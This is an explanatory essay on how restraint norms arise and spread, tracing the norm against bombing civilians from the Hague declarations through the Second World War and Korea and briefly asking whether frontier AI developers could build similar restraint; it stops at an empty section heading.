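# The norm against bombing civilians and whether AI developers can build similar restraint

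## What is a restraint norm, and how does one spread?

The norm against bombing civilians is the shared expectation that a state at war will not aim its air attacks at people who take no part in the fighting. Governments wrote down versions of it before 1939 and abandoned them during the Second World War. In 1945 British and American aircraft burned Dresden, Tokyo and dozens of other cities, under a policy their democratic governments had chosen. Today a government whose bombs kill civilians usually replies that it was aiming at something else, or that the bombs were someone else's. Air forces can still burn a city, but governments no longer think they can admit to doing it deliberately. How that change happened is a historical question that has recently become practical, because the companies that build the most advanced AI now face calls to hold back from things they are able to do.

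Strategic bombing is bombing away from the battlefield, even of a single oil refinery, meant to defeat an enemy by striking its economy or morale. Area bombing treats a whole district or city as the target, including its residents. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets, never at civilians. The rule of proportionality prohibits even a properly aimed attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military gain. Collateral damage is harm to civilians that an attacker foresees or risks but does not aim at.

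The norm is narrower than its name suggests. An air force can kill many civilians around a legitimate target and claim, sometimes truthfully, that it followed both rules. Whether it did depends on what the attackers aimed at and what they expected, and the attackers hold most of the evidence about both.

### Norms, habits, good deeds and laws

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A restraint norm is a norm against something an actor is able to do and may gain from, so a country without bombers isn't showing restraint when it doesn't bomb cities.

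Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, breaks that definition into three parts: an actor, an action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform the action or refrain from it. A community has to share all of this, and the expectation has to be specific enough that people can identify a violator. An idea or practice that lacks any of these is something other than a norm. Drinking coffee in the morning is a habit among American adults, since nobody shames those who don't. "Nobody should have to live on the streets" is a moral principle, because many people believe it and are saddened by homelessness, but it doesn't specify who must act, so they have no one in particular to blame. Giving to charity is what philosophers call supererogatory, meaning good but beyond duty, because people are praised for giving but not blamed for failing to give. By these criteria, "civilians should be spared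 the horrors of war" is only a principle, while "a state's air force must not aim at civilians" can be a norm because it specifies who must refrain and from what.

A law is also different from a norm, because it can be in force without anyone believing in it. Jurkovich recalls that illegally streaming films in her college dormitory didn't hurt anyone's standing. Her more serious example is torture, which 63 percent of Americans called "often" or "sometimes" justified in a 2016 Reuters poll, even though the United States has ratified the convention against it.

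The reverse also happens, and nuclear weapons are the best-known case. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, Tannenwald (2005) describes a taboo as an especially forceful prohibition, associated with danger and with awful consequences for breaking it. The taboo on using nuclear weapons first developed without a legal ban and despite steady resistance from the American government, which wanted to keep the option. It also developed contrary to the predictions of American military leaders. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected the use of these weapons to become accepted throughout the world. Many of his colleagues assumed the same, on the theory that armies come to accept any weapon once they have it. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to a worldwide protest movement and to states without nuclear weapons.

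### What counts as evidence of a norm

Radford's failed prediction doesn't prove that a norm was responsible. States also leave weapons unused for other reasons, such as fear of retaliation or a shortage of bombs. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, therefore looks at cases where the enemy could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons: the early years of the American nuclear monopoly, Vietnam, Britain's war in the Falklands, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Even in these cases, she claims only that the taboo is a necessary part of the explanation, alongside material causes.

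Others doubt even that. *Atomic Aversion*, a survey experiment on American attitudes, found only a weak public aversion to nuclear use; people judged it mostly by its military usefulness. A public survey can't establish what presidents and diplomats believe, but it does suggest that nuclear weapons can go unused for a long time even when public opposition to using them is fairly weak. *Nuclear Shibboleths* objects to setting "rational" explanations against "normative" ones, because each category combines separate mechanisms. Rational explanations cover both the drawbacks of using a weapon and the credibility of threats, while normative ones include continuing disputes over what a norm requires.

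What governments say when they break a rule is more informative. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the United States' explanations of why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea. It would not have needed to explain itself without an emerging norm against mines. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's complaint against the United States over the use of force. The judges held that if a state acts against a recognized rule but defends itself by appealing to exceptions within the rule, its attitude confirms the rule, whether or not the defence succeeds. They required conduct to be generally, though not perfectly, consistent with the rule, and states to treat departures as breaches. Declarations of support alone were not enough.

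Jurkovich thinks this kind of talk is weak evidence. Governments that pledged money for Syrian relief in 2017 also said they were doing the right thing, and she doubts that other states would have punished them for failing to pay. She thinks only the reaction to a breach shows that a norm exists. Her objection is strong against statements made to win praise but much weaker against excuses, because a government explaining why it bombed a hospital expects blame, and blame for a breach is what Jurkovich tells researchers to look for. Denying or hiding an attack also suggests that a government expects blame, though armed forces keep secrets for many other reasons. The most persuasive sign may be an air force passing up a valuable target it could hit without fear of reprisal, because it gives up a military advantage to follow the rule.

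None of this shows that civilians are safe. Finnemore and Sikkink deliberately separate whether a norm exists from whether behaviour changes, because otherwise nobody could ask whether the norm affects behaviour. A government that bombs a market and lies about it has broken the norm, but acknowledges it by lying. A strong norm can also draw attention away from similar harms that it doesn't cover. Tannenwald suggests that the nuclear taboo may have shielded other weapons from criticism, and notes that the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam but dropped conventional bombs there equal in tonnage to dozens of Hiroshima bombs.

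### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the career of a successful norm into three stages: emergence, cascade and internalization.

Norms emerge through norm entrepreneurs, people or bodies that campaign for others to adopt them. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, saw the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He wanted armies to treat the wounded and those who cared for them as neutral. Commanders already considered it proper to keep captured medical staff as spoils of war, so the campaigners had to replace that idea with their own. Entrepreneurs also need an organization to work from. In most cases, somebody has to write the norm into specific international rules before it can spread far, because until then people disagree about what counts as a breach.

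If enough states adopt a norm, it reaches a tipping point and then cascades, meaning that adoption by some states leads others to adopt it quickly. It took from 1848 to 1930 for the first twenty states to give women the vote, but some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Before 1930, no country had given women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organizations. After 1930, countries did so without such pressure. Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the faster spread to pressure between states, in the form of diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes backed by material rewards or sanctions. Governments respond to this pressure because their standing abroad supports their legitimacy at home, because they want to belong, and because their leaders want to think well of themselves.

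At the internalization stage, actors follow the norm without much calculation. Few people now debate, for example, whether medics should have immunity in war. Professional training contributes a good deal to internalization by teaching new officers and lawyers what their profession takes for granted.

Many norms never reach the tipping point after which they spread widely. Temperance never did, although its movement shared many organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. One explanation, which Finnemore and Sikkink take from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from cause to harm is short. The political scientist Richard Price disputes this, pointing out that chemical weapons are no more terrible than several other weapons that states never singled out for prohibition.

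Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely tips before a third of all states have adopted it. Twenty states were about a third of the total in 1930. By May 1997, sixty states, again about a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel land mines, and Finnemore and Sikkink count 124 that had accepted the treaty that December. They call the estimate tentative and concede that no one has a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when one will. It would be a mistake to assume the same fraction holds for a group of a different kind or size.

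Which states adopt a norm also matters. A "critical" state is one without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. A country that neither made nor used land mines gave up nothing by renouncing them, but France and Britain produced them, and their decision to support the treaty in mid-1997 may well have helped set off the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm can spread without unanimous support, as the land mine ban did even though the United States stayed out.

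### Thresholds

A country that gives up a weapon may lose a war to one that kept it, a risk countries did not face when they gave women the vote before their neighbours did. Each government's willingness to hold back therefore depends on how many others are already doing so. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) analysed the consequences of such choices in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*.

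His models cover any yes-or-no decision whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people have made it. A person's threshold is the number, or share, of others who must act before that person will. For example, a crowd of 100 people might include one person with each threshold for rioting from 0 to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else, which is enough for the person at 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

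Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the crowd's average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot now ends with one rioter. The instigator still breaks the window, and no one joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

The general rule is short. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

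r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops where F(r) = r. In the original crowd F stays one person ahead of r until everybody is in. In the altered crowd the two meet at 1 percent.

Granovetter remarks that a newspaper would report radicals in one square and solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker in the other, although the crowds are nearly identical. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives a more extreme case, a group in which every member needs to see just one other person act. Its members are far more willing to act than the crowd that rioted, but they do nothing because nobody will go first. So we can't tell how many people want or believe in restraint from how many practise it, and we still need to check a wave of compliance for excuses, blame and sacrifice before calling it a norm.

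Real groups are probably less fragile than the two crowds suggest. Macy and Evtushenko replaced the exact trigger with a probability, so that people occasionally acted too early or hung back too long. This small amount of noise removed most of the unpredictability, because someone would usually act early and keep the chain going, and even a group with no instigator could start by accident. The effect grew with the size of the group, so it is less reassuring where the actors are few. Any account of restraint also has to allow for people dropping out again, which Granovetter's simplest version rules out. Macy and Evtushenko did allow it, and each departure can bring others with it.

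Unlike the life cycle, the basic model counts everyone equally, though a government may be waiting for one particular rival to adopt the norm. It also takes thresholds as given, though a norm entrepreneur works mostly to lower them.

### Restraint on use, release and development

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest existing level of capability. Such a company can hold back at three points. Restraint on use limits what people may do with a finished model, as when a developer forbids its customers to produce propaganda with it. Restraint on release limits who gets the model, and when. Restraint on development limits what the company builds or how fast it builds it, and the calls of autumn 2026 to slow frontier AI were for restraint of this kind. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*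 (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) draws similar lines for machine-written propaganda. It separates measures taken during a model's design and construction from measures governing access to it, such as usage restrictions and new norms about release, and it raises the possibility that an industry might set its own norms. A breach of restraint on development is harder to spot than a breach of restraint on release, because outsiders can usually tell that a company has released a model, but training takes place on the company's own computers. Jurkovich's distinctions apply here as well. "AI should be developed safely" specifies neither an actor nor an act. "No frontier developer should release a model that has failed its own safety tests" specifies both, but it becomes a norm only when other people blame a company that does so.

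## Why did the early rules against bombing cities fail?

Governments made the first international rule against bombing from the air in 1899, before the aeroplane was invented. At the Hague peace conference, they promised in *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years* not to drop explosives from balloons or "by other new methods of a similar nature". The promise applied only in wars between countries that had made it, and it lapsed as soon as a country that hadn't joined the fighting. The historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2024), in *Defeating Death Only with Death*, sees an element of make-believe in the ban. Governments accepted it because they didn't expect balloons to do much damage, and the five-year limit left them free to use more effective methods later.

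A second conference in 1907 renewed the ban until the end of a third, which never met because of the First World War. The retired air commodore Peter Gray records in *The Gloves Will Have To Come Off* that the British General Staff dismissed the renewal during the war. Germany and its three allies had never ratified it, so it bound nobody.

The 1907 conference also prohibited bombarding undefended towns, villages and buildings "by whatever means". This rule, Article 25, came from land warfare, where an army has little reason to shell a town it can walk into. An aircraft can't occupy a town, so the word "undefended" lost most of its meaning in air warfare. British staff officers admitted that both sides were unsure what counted as a defence, and whether an open town lost its protection if it contained something of military use.

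In 1911, during Italy's invasion of Libya, Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti threw the first recorded bombs from an aeroplane, each weighing about a kilo and a half. He carried three in a case and one in his jacket pocket, according to a letter quoted in *Blockbusters, Nukes, and Drones* (Evangelista 2016). By 1915 German airships were bombing Britain. Germany justified the raids as retaliation for a naval blockade that it considered illegal, and Britain retaliated in turn. Bombing was so inaccurate that crews on both sides could aim at a dock and hit almost anything. On 13 June 1917 German aircraft attacking London's docks, railways and warehouses hit an East End school and killed or injured 120 children.

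Some officers concluded that attacking civilians was useful. Bellamy's *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* recounts that in 1918 Frederick Sykes, the chief of the British air staff, recommended the wholesale bombing of crowded industrial centres to destroy workers' morale. The Italian theorist Giulio Douhet argued that attacking cities at the outset would make wars shorter and so more humane. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, said that the army's aim was to defeat the enemy's army, while the RAF's was "to defeat the enemy nation".

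Air forces didn't need a theory to bomb people in the colonies. British aircraft bombed villages in Kurdistan and elsewhere to suppress resistance, a practice the RAF called air control. The RAF's 1922 operations manual had a separate chapter on war against an "uncivilised enemy". The assumption that the laws of war protected only equals was already old. Gray cites an 1898 lecture to British officers in which the speaker said that no code of ethics could apply between the English and the Zulus. Charles Portal and Arthur Harris, who later directed the bombing of Germany, both held commands in the colonies between the wars.

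### Rules that nobody ratified

In the winter of 1922–23, lawyers and military experts from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands met at The Hague and drafted the first full code of air warfare. The code is the second part of *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923). Article 22 prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians, to damage private property without military character, or to injure non-combatants. Article 24 allowed bombing only against a military objective, meaning something whose destruction would give the attacker an obvious military advantage. The permitted objectives were military forces, works and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use.

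The same article set different rules for cities near the ground fighting and cities farther away. Near the fighting, an air force could bomb a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians, an early version of proportionality. Elsewhere, it could not bomb towns as such, and its aircraft had to "abstain from bombing" a legitimate target if they could not hit it without indiscriminately bombing the population.

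No government ratified the code. Britain, France and the Netherlands were especially opposed, and Gray explains that states would not restrict their use of a largely untested weapon with obvious potential. The drafting also had gaps. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Air Bombardment Regulation* (1934) pointed out that the rules never defined aerial bombardment, though it still described them as the best available sketch of a future treaty. J. M. Spaight, an Air Ministry official who had been one of Britain's delegates, wrote that "the cities will be bombed, whatever rule is laid down". He wanted to regulate bombing because he believed civilized states would probably honour such rules, whereas attempts to ban new weapons outright had failed since the medieval Church condemned the crossbow.

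Governments tried for an outright ban anyway. The disarmament conference that opened at Geneva in February 1932 gave each of its 59 delegations one vote, so countries without bombers could vote to abolish them at no loss. In the British cabinet, Stanley Baldwin proposed scrapping all the world's military and naval aircraft and controlling civil aviation too. France refused. Britain's Air Ministry objected that a country fighting for survival would use whatever it had, and that once a total ban collapsed, no rules would be left to limit the bombing. It also wanted to keep bombing in India, Aden and Iraq. Germany walked out for good in October 1933, which effectively ended the conference.

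German and Italian aircraft destroyed the Basque town of Guernica in April 1937, in support of Franco in the Spanish Civil War. The following March, Mussolini personally ordered an attack on the "demographic centre" of Barcelona. Japan was bombing Chinese towns around the same time. In response, Britain took three principles to the League of Nations, which adopted them in September 1938 at an assembly of 49 states. Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament, lists them: the intentional bombing of civilians is illegal, targets must be legitimate and identifiable military objectives, and attackers must not bomb nearby civilians through negligence. The resolution's preamble, in the National Library of New Zealand's copy, adds that there is "no military necessity" for bombing civilians, a claim Douhet and Trenchard denied.

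The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938) said the proposals had little more than "a melancholy academic interest". It argued that such an agreement has to be practicable and that everyone has to be confident others will keep it. Six months later a member of Parliament asked when the resolution would take effect, and the minister replied that the government was considering the matter.

### Why Britain and Germany held back at first

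On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked each of the main European governments to declare that its forces would under no circumstances bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, "upon the understanding" that its opponents would follow the same rule (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom*, 1939). Britain and France welcomed the appeal. Hitler's answer, which the British foreign secretary read out in Parliament, endorsed it "unconditionally" but also required opposing air forces to keep to the rule (Hansard, *War and Civilians German Declarations*, 1939).

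The promises did not protect Poland. A British minister later told Parliament that German aircraft had bombed Warsaw six times on the day of the appeal (Hansard, 1943). When Lord Strabolgi asked in 1939 whether Hitler's assurance covered the Polish front, the foreign secretary said he could see nothing in the wording to exclude it. Britain did not bomb German cities in response to the bombing of Warsaw.

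Restraint between Britain and Germany, however, held for months, and on the British side it was strict. In September 1938 the Air Council had told Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, that it must at first attack only targets that were "manifestly and unmistakably military", and only if it could expect to confine the damage to them. Wrage notes in *Compliance with Aerial Bombing Norms* that the RAF would not even bomb German warships in dry dock for fear of killing civilians.

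This restraint is weaker evidence of a norm than it looks, because Britain badly feared reprisals. *The Pre-History of Royal Air Force Area Bombing, 1917-1942* (Thin, 2008) reports that Germany had 2,130 bombers to Britain's 536. Britain also needed American sympathy, which it might have lost by killing German civilians. The chief of the air staff, Cyril Newall, doubted that the limits would last, but wrote that Britain "obviously cannot be the first" to abandon them. Many ministers, including the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, did think it wrong to attack civilians, but prudence favored the same policy. Hitler kept personal control of German bombing policy and had his own reason to wait. According to one account, which Wrage follows, he hoped the threat of air attack would frighten Britain into a settlement.

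### How restraint gave way

On 14 May 1940, German bombers burned the centre of Rotterdam while the Dutch commander was negotiating the city's surrender. About 850 people died, though wartime reports put the number at 30,000. The British cabinet then allowed attacks on industrial targets in Germany. Bomber Command had already learned that it couldn't fly there by day, because on two of its three major daylight raids in late 1939 it had lost half the aircraft sent. So it sent crews at night to bomb oil plants and railways, which they could seldom find.

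In July 1940, before any heavy bombing of London, Portal, then head of Bomber Command, proposed making German civilians a target, and the air staff refused. On the night of 24 August, German aircraft bombed central London, apparently by mistake. Winston Churchill, who had replaced Chamberlain in May, sent bombers to Berlin the next night. Hitler publicly promised to destroy British cities, and on 7 September the German air force began the Blitz, a bombing campaign that killed more than 40,000 British civilians by the following May. After the Germans devastated Coventry in November, the RAF attacked Mannheim on 16 December. The historian Tami Biddle, in *Morality of British area bombing*, identifies this as the first time the British targeted a city itself.

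For most of 1941, crews kept reporting that they had hit factories and railway yards. David Butt, a civil servant, checked their claims against photographs taken on raids in June and July. His report, quoted in War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, found that only one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target got within five miles of it, an area of almost eighty square miles. The proportion was two in five under a full moon, one in fifteen under a new moon, and one in ten over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. These figures excluded crews that had not claimed to attack.

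Bomber Command could now either stop bombing Germany or choose targets large enough to find. On 14 February 1942, a directive ordered it to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially that of industrial workers. According to the documentary *Area bombing*, the British government would have considered such an order illegal before the war. According to Thin, the directive probably changed little, because most of the bombing was already of this kind.

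Harris took command later that month and chose Lübeck for a demonstration raid. The directive listed the old port only as an alternative industrial target, but the city was weakly defended and easy to find, and its narrow streets of timbered houses would burn. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, a chapter of its official history of the air war, counts 234 aircraft in the raid, 1,425 buildings destroyed and 312 people dead. Over 90 percent of the destroyed and badly damaged buildings were homes. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, argued that "dehousing" workers was worthwhile even if no bomb hit a factory. Other advisers disputed its military value, but Harris and Portal, by now chief of the air staff, continued the bombing.

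The raids grew deadlier as the bomber force grew. In July 1943 British incendiaries started a firestorm in Hamburg, and the attacks on the city that month killed between 34,000 and 43,000 people. In February 1945 British and American bombers destroyed the centre of Dresden. Thin gives a range of 25,000 to 40,000 deaths in Dresden, but a commission of historians later concluded that no more than 25,000 people died. Estimates of deaths from bombing across Germany range from about 350,000 to nearly 600,000.

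Ministers kept describing the targets as military, and Wrage cites surveys showing that most Britons still believed this in 1944. Ministers may not have needed to deceive the majority. Opinion on bombing German civilians was evenly split in October 1940, and Ó Gráda reports that by April 1941, after months of the Blitz, 55 percent approved and 36 percent did not.

### From precision to firebombing

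The United States had condemned the bombing of cities more firmly than any other country. In a 1937 message to the League of Nations, preserved by the National Library of New Zealand, Secretary of State Cordell Hull said his government objected to any general bombing of a large populated area. In December 1939, Roosevelt's *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* asked American firms to consider such attacks before selling to the countries responsible.

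American air doctrine was consistent with these statements. Planners intended crews to fly by day and use an advanced bombsight to destroy particular factories and refineries. From August 1942, American crews over Europe did somewhat better than the British at hitting shipyards and oil plants, but lost many aircraft doing it. When cloud hid their targets, as it often did over Germany, they bombed by radar, with which they could find a city much more easily than a factory. Commanders continued to name railway yards as the targets while loading incendiaries, which are of little use against rails but very effective against the houses around them. Evangelista describes the result as treating the population centres that contained military targets as if they were the targets.

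The American claim to precision lasted only a few months over Japan. From November 1944, American bombers attacked aircraft factories by day from high altitude, but strong winds and cloud spoiled their aim. General Curtis LeMay, who took over in January 1945, sent them in low at night with incendiaries. Estimates of the number of people killed in the Tokyo raid on the night of 9–10 March range from about 80,000 to more than 100,000. American bombers then burned about sixty other Japanese cities before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

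The rules failed partly because of technical difficulty, but hatred also made bombing cities easier. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, two-thirds of Americans favoured bombing Japanese cities indiscriminately, and in a poll seven months later a tenth supported exterminating Japan's civilians. When pollsters asked after the war what people would have done with the atomic bomb, only 4 percent said they would have refused to use it.

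### What broke the restraint

Each side blamed the other for starting the bombing of cities, and the order of events in 1940 shows that retaliation played a real part. Every pledge of September 1939 depended on the enemy showing the same restraint, and aircraft that missed their targets by miles were bound to make it look as if the enemy had broken it. A navigator's error over London could therefore end an understanding that neither government had yet decided to abandon. Retaliation explains less about what came later. Portal made his proposal before the Blitz, and the heaviest Allied raids came when Germany had few bombers left to attack with.

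In the same exchange of 1939, Germany promised to observe the treaty against poison gas but reserved "full liberty of action" if its enemy broke it. This promise was as conditional as the one about bombing, yet neither side used gas on the European battlefields. One difference is that any use of gas would have been an obvious breach, whereas both air forces were bombing permitted targets every week. They could justify each new raid by reading "military objective" slightly more broadly than before, so no single raid clearly broke the rules.

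In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro compares bombing, gas and submarine attacks on merchant ships, all of which governments had tried to restrict between the wars. He argues that whether restraint held depended mostly on each armed service's culture, meaning its settled beliefs about how wars should be fought. A service built around a method plans for it, equips itself for it and recommends it to ministers. Neither side's army had much use for gas. The RAF, however, had justified its independence from the army and navy by its ability to bomb an enemy's homeland, while the Luftwaffe had prepared mainly to support armies. On this view, Britain was always more likely than Germany to press for a wider bombing war.

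Thin's research supports Legro's account of Britain. When the Air Ministry calculated the bomb load for its ideal bomber, it expected 90 percent of the bombs aimed at a factory to miss, so it multiplied the load by ten. Thin takes this as a sign that the RAF wanted to hit the surrounding civilians all along, but it could as easily show that the RAF had accepted that its bombing would be inaccurate. Thin also concedes that his account of the late 1930s needs more research. Gray reads the records differently and finds that officers took the law seriously and were ready to accept tight limits. The two accounts are compatible if the officers sincerely accepted the limits but also expected them to fail.

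The American case is harder for Legro to explain. The United States entered the war with a doctrine of precision bombing and a president who had campaigned against bombing cities, but it carried out the deadliest raids of the war. The Luftwaffe also bombed London for months when it had no army to support. Doctrine may decide who escalates first and how readily, but these cases suggest that an air force will abandon its doctrine under enough pressure.

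Much of that pressure came from inaccurate bombing, although Wrage points out that inaccuracy had the opposite effect in 1939, when leaders who didn't trust their crews kept them away from cities altogether. Britain still had alternatives to area bombing after Butt's findings. Under the abstention rule in Article 24, a force that could not place its bombs within five miles of a factory should have stayed away. Henry Tizard, scientific adviser to the air staff, and the physicist Patrick Blackett wanted Bomber Command to do more against German submarines. The government chose to widen the target instead, and that choice depended on its existing views about killing civilians. The area raids continued even though crews' aim had improved greatly by 1945.

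Ward Thomas, in *The Ethics of Destruction* (2001), stresses that the rules had little agreement behind them. Almost everyone accepted that killing innocent people was wrong, but they disagreed about whether a munitions worker was innocent and whether a nation's morale was a military objective. Wrage, who follows Thomas closely, argues that the norm held while moral principle, limited technology and national interest all favoured it, and gave way after mid-1940 as each of them shifted. This explanation fits the chronology better than any single cause does, but it also implies that the norm had not yet required a government to give up something it badly wanted.

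The early rules may have failed partly because they were written before governments had experience of bombing, though the evidence from other weapons is limited and mixed. Before a weapon is used, governments don't know what they would be giving up, so they insist on time limits and exceptions, and drafters can't tell which definitions will matter. The problems with the word "undefended" became obvious only once aircraft had bombed towns. The history of gas gives this explanation some support. Germany evaded an 1899 ban on gas projectiles by releasing chlorine from cylinders in 1915, while the 1925 treaty, written after that experience, held between the European powers in the next war. But Italy used gas in Ethiopia after 1925, and the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted in 1995 before any army had fielded them, has largely held. Vague drafting also only partly explains the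 failure. Article 24 was fairly precise, and it failed because the states that would have had to obey it declined to ratify it.

### The supreme emergency defence

Some defenders of the British raids accept that the raids broke a moral rule but argue that Britain was right to break it. Churchill spoke of a "supreme emergency" in 1940, and the political theorist Michael Walzer developed the phrase into an argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer holds that civilians have a right not to be attacked, which a government may override only if the danger is so close that no other means of fighting is left. The danger must also be of an unusual and horrifying kind, such as massacre or enslavement, not just defeat. He thought Britain met both conditions against Nazi Germany from the fall of France until the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war. He considered the bombing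 of German cities after that point wrong, along with the bombing of Japanese cities.

Walzer believes that even the justified raids left those responsible guilty, and he approved of Britain's refusal to honour Harris after the war. The philosopher Brian Orend agrees that choosing whether to carry out such raids is a tragedy in which every option is seriously wrong, and he considers an absolute ban unrealistic.

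Bellamy rejects the exception. He argues that a right that lapses when the stakes are high enough is conditional, yet Walzer elsewhere insists that such rights can't be overridden for the greater good. The exception is also easy to abuse, because most governments at war believe they face catastrophe. Bosnian Serb leaders could have made the same argument in the 1990s. And a government can't know in advance whether the killing will save it, so only a government that survives can use the excuse.

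His historical objection is that Britain did not have to choose between bombing cities and losing the war, and that the RAF had made this choice look real by preparing for little else. He points to John Slessor, an RAF officer who argued in the early 1930s for using aircraft against an enemy army's supply lines. That would have been a better alternative before Dunkirk than after it, when Britain no longer had an army in France to support. Slessor also provides weak support for the objection, since Thin quotes a 1938 paper of his that reserves the right to bomb enemy civilians in reprisal. But Britain could still have attacked submarines and shipping throughout, and Walzer's first condition requires that no such alternative exist.

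The most damaging objection to Walzer's argument concerns timing. Ó Gráda observes that during the months Walzer counts as an emergency, the RAF was incapable of the bombing his argument is meant to excuse. Its bombing became really effective only from 1943, when the threat to Britain's survival had passed. Even if Walzer is right about 1940, his defence covers only the raids that achieved least, not those on Hamburg, Dresden or Tokyo.

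## When did bombing civilians become shameful?

Even in 1945, American officials did not admit to bombing civilians. After Dresden, Secretary of War Henry Stimson assured the public that the policy against "terror bombings" had not changed. When reporters asked about Tokyo, the air force general Lauris Norstad said his service still practised pinpoint bombing. President Truman described Hiroshima as "a Japanese Army base". The historian Sahr Conway-Lanz (2014), in *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II*, treats these statements as evidence that the norm survived the war. By that measure, bombing civilians was already shameful while the United States was burning Japan, which makes the norm's return hard to date. Over the next three decades the denials changed very little, but far fewer people accepted them.

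The victors tried German and Japanese leaders for killing civilians, but charged none of them over air raids, which would have raised questions about the Allies' own bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. Conway-Lanz believes the trials strengthened the norm anyway, because Americans who had punished others for killing civilians needed to show that their own conduct was different. The effect was slow to appear. In August 1945, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima, according to a Gallup poll that Ó Gráda cites, and for four years after the war, casual talk of bombing cities in the next war was common.

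In 1949, when the navy and air force were competing for money, a group of admirals told Congress that strategic bombing was militarily unsound and "morally wrong". The secretary of the air force, Stuart Symington, replied that his service did not favour the mass bombing of civilians, although attacks on industry would inevitably kill some. Both sides assumed that an air force which aimed at civilians would lose the argument. Airmen had not always assumed this. *Most Humane of All Weapons*, a study of the debates between the world wars, finds that many of them rejected the distinction between civilians and combatants as the standard for judging air power and defended destruction or deterrence instead.

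### Korea

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Within days Washington authorized General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, to bomb airfields, depots, troop columns and "other such purely military targets" in the North. Emmett O'Donnell, the head of MacArthur's bomber force, wanted to burn five industrial cities. He suggested that MacArthur first announce that he was reluctantly adopting the methods that "brought Japan to its knees". MacArthur answered that he was not prepared to go that far yet, but that he would accept it as part of war if bombs aimed at a real military objective missed and killed people. George Stratemeyer, who commanded the American air forces in the region, then prohibited attacks on urban areas as such. A memorandum from his staff recommended reasonable care to avoid giving anyone a basis for claims of "illegal" attacks on cities.

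Kim (2012) argues in *Limited War, Unlimited Targets* that these limits protected fewer people than Conway-Lanz once supposed. Most of the military targets were in or near crowded districts, and the bombers were inaccurate. In July 1950, air force analysts calculated that a B-29 had to drop 209 bombs for an 80 percent chance of hitting a target measuring 20 by 500 feet. The South Korean government, an American ally, counted 4,250 people killed by bombing in Seoul between June and September.

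China entered the war that autumn, and the limits lasted only a few days after its troops began winning. On 3 November Stratemeyer asked to burn Sinuiju, a city of more than 60,000 people on the Chinese border. MacArthur refused because he planned to use its buildings, but he allowed Stratemeyer to burn Kanggye and any other town of military value "as a lesson". By that evening he had approved burning Sinuiju too. Two days later he declared every installation, facility and village in North Korea a military target, except for some hydroelectric plants and a city near the Soviet border. Stratemeyer drafted an order to destroy every "factory, city, and village", and MacArthur had him add that, under present circumstances, these "can only be regarded as military installations". On 8 November American aircraft dropped 500 tons of incendiaries on Sinuiju and destroyed 60 percent of it. By the end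 of the war, eighteen of North Korea's twenty-two major cities had been at least half destroyed by bombing, according to the air force's own assessors.

In public, the military still presented its bombing as carefully aimed. Press releases reported strikes on "supply centers", which were often whole towns, or on "buildings", and by late 1951 the air force claimed to have hit more than 145,000 of these. In August 1951 MacArthur's successor, Matthew Ridgway, suggested that the releases name "more definite military targets", such as tanks, so that nobody could cite them as proof of wanton attacks on towns. American newspapers mostly repeated what the military told them. Conway-Lanz checked twelve dailies' coverage of the burning of Sinuiju and found that ten described the city as a supply base or something similar.

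The journalist Freda Kirchwey thought that the Second World War had hardened Americans to the killing of whole populations, but she predicted that they would soon react against the American bombing of Korea. Young, the historian who quotes her in *Bombing Civilians*, finds no sign that most Americans ever did.

### Did intention make a difference?

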